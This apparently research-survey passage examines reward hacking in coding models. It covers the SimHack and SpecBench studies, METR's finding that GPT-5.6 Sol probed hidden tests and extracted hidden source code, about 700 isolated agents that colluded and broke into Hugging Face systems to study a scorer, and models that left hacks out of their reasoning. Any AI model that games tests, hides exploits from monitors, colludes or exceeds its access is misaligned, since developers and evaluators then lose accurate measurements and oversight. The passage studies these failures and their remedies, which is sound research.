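The habit carried over to other tasks. The team tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems, with some tests visible and others hidden. An AI monitor looked for programs that copied expected values from the visible tests. Among programs that passed those tests, the share it flagged rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after reinforcement learning, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B. The monitor agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the increase is large. The models had learned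 to override a check but copied answers on the new problems, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a single way to cheat.

### How sudden is the takeover?

Hacking can seem to appear suddenly even when its odds grow at a constant rate. Suppose that each training step multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.1, starting from one program in 1,000. The hacking rate is then 1% after 24 steps, 9% after 48, 49% after 72 and 90% after 96. Someone who read 50 programs at step 24 would probably find no hacks, but 48 steps later about half of all programs would be hacks.

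*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a more detailed model of this kind to forecast the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. For each training problem, the simulator keeps the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other result. At every step it draws outcomes from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using rules fitted to real training runs. Under these rules, a hack on one problem makes hacks on other problems more likely.

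The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for a forecast from five real runs of the same recipe. They also used the simulator to choose a better order for the training problems, which nearly doubled the time the model could train before hacking took over.

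This is some of the best evidence for the manageable reading in coding, because the forecast carried over to a larger model, but it applies only to known exploits. The researchers had built two loopholes into the tests and had detectors for both, and the new recipes used the same pool of problems. The starting rate of hacking did not reliably predict when onset would occur, since some models that hacked more at the start reached it later. Onset times also differed between runs of the same recipe, so the simulator predicts a range.

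More hacking doesn't always mean that the true reward is falling. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates the two. If a verifier accepts a share p of outputs and a share q of the accepted outputs are hacks, the share of correct outputs is

p × (1 − q)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that acceptance rises from 40% to 80% while the share of hacks among accepted outputs rises from 10% to 40%. Correct outputs still increase, from 36% to 48%, despite much more hacking. If acceptance then reaches 90% and hacks make up 70% of accepted outputs, correct outputs fall to 27%. The true reward peaks when the growing share of hacks begins to remove more correct outputs than higher acceptance adds.

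Some runs have no such peak because the true reward never rises. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models for 500 steps on hard programming problems. The tests that determined the reward had three known loopholes. A stricter evaluator that blocked all three checked the same programs. When the prompt described the loopholes, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose while the pass rate under the strict evaluator stayed near zero. As in the rebound study, the models could earn little reward by solving the problems legitimately instead of using the exploit.

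The true reward can also decline when the policy merely misleads the verifier. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), 150 steps of training against a weakened verifier lowered the true reward from 0.731 to 0.667, while the verifier's score was 0.940. Training against an exact verifier for the same number of steps raised the true reward to 0.871. Answer length stayed unremarkable, so a check for padding would not have revealed the problem.

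### Do stronger agents game their tests more?

*SpecBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, gives evidence against a simple version of Wang and colleagues' argument that hacking gets worse as models become more capable. It has 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent sees tests that check one feature at a time, while hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the written specification.

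All of the models nearly saturated the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models but never zero, and it tended to grow with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000 lines.

The measure of capability, each model's score on MMLU, is coarse. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects and doesn't test whether a model can build software or find flaws in a test suite. The models also differ in their training, and some ran inside different coding tools.

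The trend is also weak evidence about gaming. Nearly every visible score is close to 100%, so the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score, and a smaller gap for stronger models mostly means that they write better programs. Manual inspection supports this, because deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

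In one of the rare exploits, an agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

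The SpecBench results are therefore evidence against the claim that greater capability always widens the gap between proxy and true reward. They don't show that stronger models are less able or less likely to attack a scorer when they have reason to.

Hu and colleagues measured something closer to that tendency. They showed each of 14 models ten programs from a model that had learned to alter the test runner's reports, then gave the model being tested a different problem. Claude Opus 4.7 used the hack in 85% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Most of the weaker open models also stayed near zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs both the skill and the willingness to use the hack, and that a low rate can reflect a lack of either.

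### When cheating makes the score unreadable

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task it used an intermediate submission to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

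The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Estimate is beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR's usual rule may understate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not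 far beyond its competitors.

This is a new kind of difficulty for drawing an overoptimization curve, which requires a gold score that optimization doesn't affect. Here, the model's behaviour interfered with the measurement of its own ability. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can change how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

The following month, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went much further and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

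The attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the benchmark. They already knew how to produce the expected answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a general way to deceive or alter the scorer.

This is adversarial Goodhart in the narrow sense that Gao and colleagues used in 2022, when they warned that their trends might not hold under it. The agents reasoned about their scorer and acted on their beliefs about it, some of which were false. METR based its conclusion about motive on the agents' messages and written reasoning. The investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse this material because there was so much of it, and they describe these AI analysts as often unreliable.

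### A new regime or faulty tests?

One interpretation is that capable agents have created a new regime, in which optimization includes deliberately searching for ways around the scorer. If so, repairs will help only temporarily, because better agents will find loopholes that nobody knew about. Failures could then appear suddenly with a new generation of models, as in the simulated environments with phase transitions. The theory of fixed objectives also supports this interpretation, since a more capable agent can reach more outcomes that its proxy fails to rule out.

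Under this interpretation, detected cheating may also become rarer as agents get better at hiding it. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Hu and colleagues found some concealment even in small models that had no training incentive to conceal. When they hacked, two Qwen models left the hack out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases, and Llama and Gemma models did so in nearly all cases.

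The other interpretation is that developers built faulty environments and can repair them. Most of the clearest cases have an identifiable fault: write access to the tests, cheats in the training data, a test runner that accepts altered reports, or impossible tasks. If so, hacking should stay rare and the true reward should keep rising once developers remove such faults.

Countdown-Code provides the best support for this view. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. Penalizing models for altering files also reduced hacking to below 20% while the true reward kept improving, and it only required comparing the files before and after. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reused the task with demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats.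 A method that combined the test reward with learning from demonstrations performed nearly as well as training on the gold reward, with little hacking.

Other repairs worked less well. Explicit prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced hacking in Hu and colleagues' experiments but didn't prevent it. In Countdown-Code, a strict prohibition suppressed hacking, but the true reward fell to zero. Wu and Tang reduced rewards for attempts whose internal activations resembled the activations for sentences about taking shortcuts. This lowered the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B.

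Better tests had mixed effects in SpecBench. Adding visible tests that combined several features shrank the gap on one database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but more test coverage on the C compiler task increased the gap by 25 points. Deng and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that loopholes had begun to appear faster than people could filter or fix them.

Both interpretations can be partly right, because a fault makes hacking possible and the agent's ability determines whether it finds the fault. To separate them, researchers could repair every known fault in one environment, train increasingly capable models in it, and check each model's work with an exact score that the model could neither see nor influence. If hacking stayed rare, the environment would have been at fault. If hacking returned through new exploits as the models became more capable, repair would not be enough.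 None of the studies above ran this test. Wu and Tang's models rarely hacked after training without access to the tests, but they were small, and nobody tried a series of stronger models in the same environment.

Researchers have published gold and proxy reward curves side by side for small models that can tamper with their tests, as in Countdown-Code and experiments by Hu and colleagues. The horizontal axis of those curves is training steps, while the 2022 curves use KL divergence, so the two sets can't be compared directly. No developer appears to have published such curves for a frontier coding agent during training.

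The nearest substitute is an earlier study in SpecBench's appendix, in which three frontier models revised GPU programs for up to 100 steps. The proxy was the speed of the program by itself, and the real goal was the speed of a full training workload that used it. The gap between success on the two grew gradually, from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100, but the models' weights didn't change, and the gap can grow while real performance stays flat. The study also counted a program as a hack whenever it ran faster alone without speeding up the full workload, which can happen when an honest change improves a small part of a large system.
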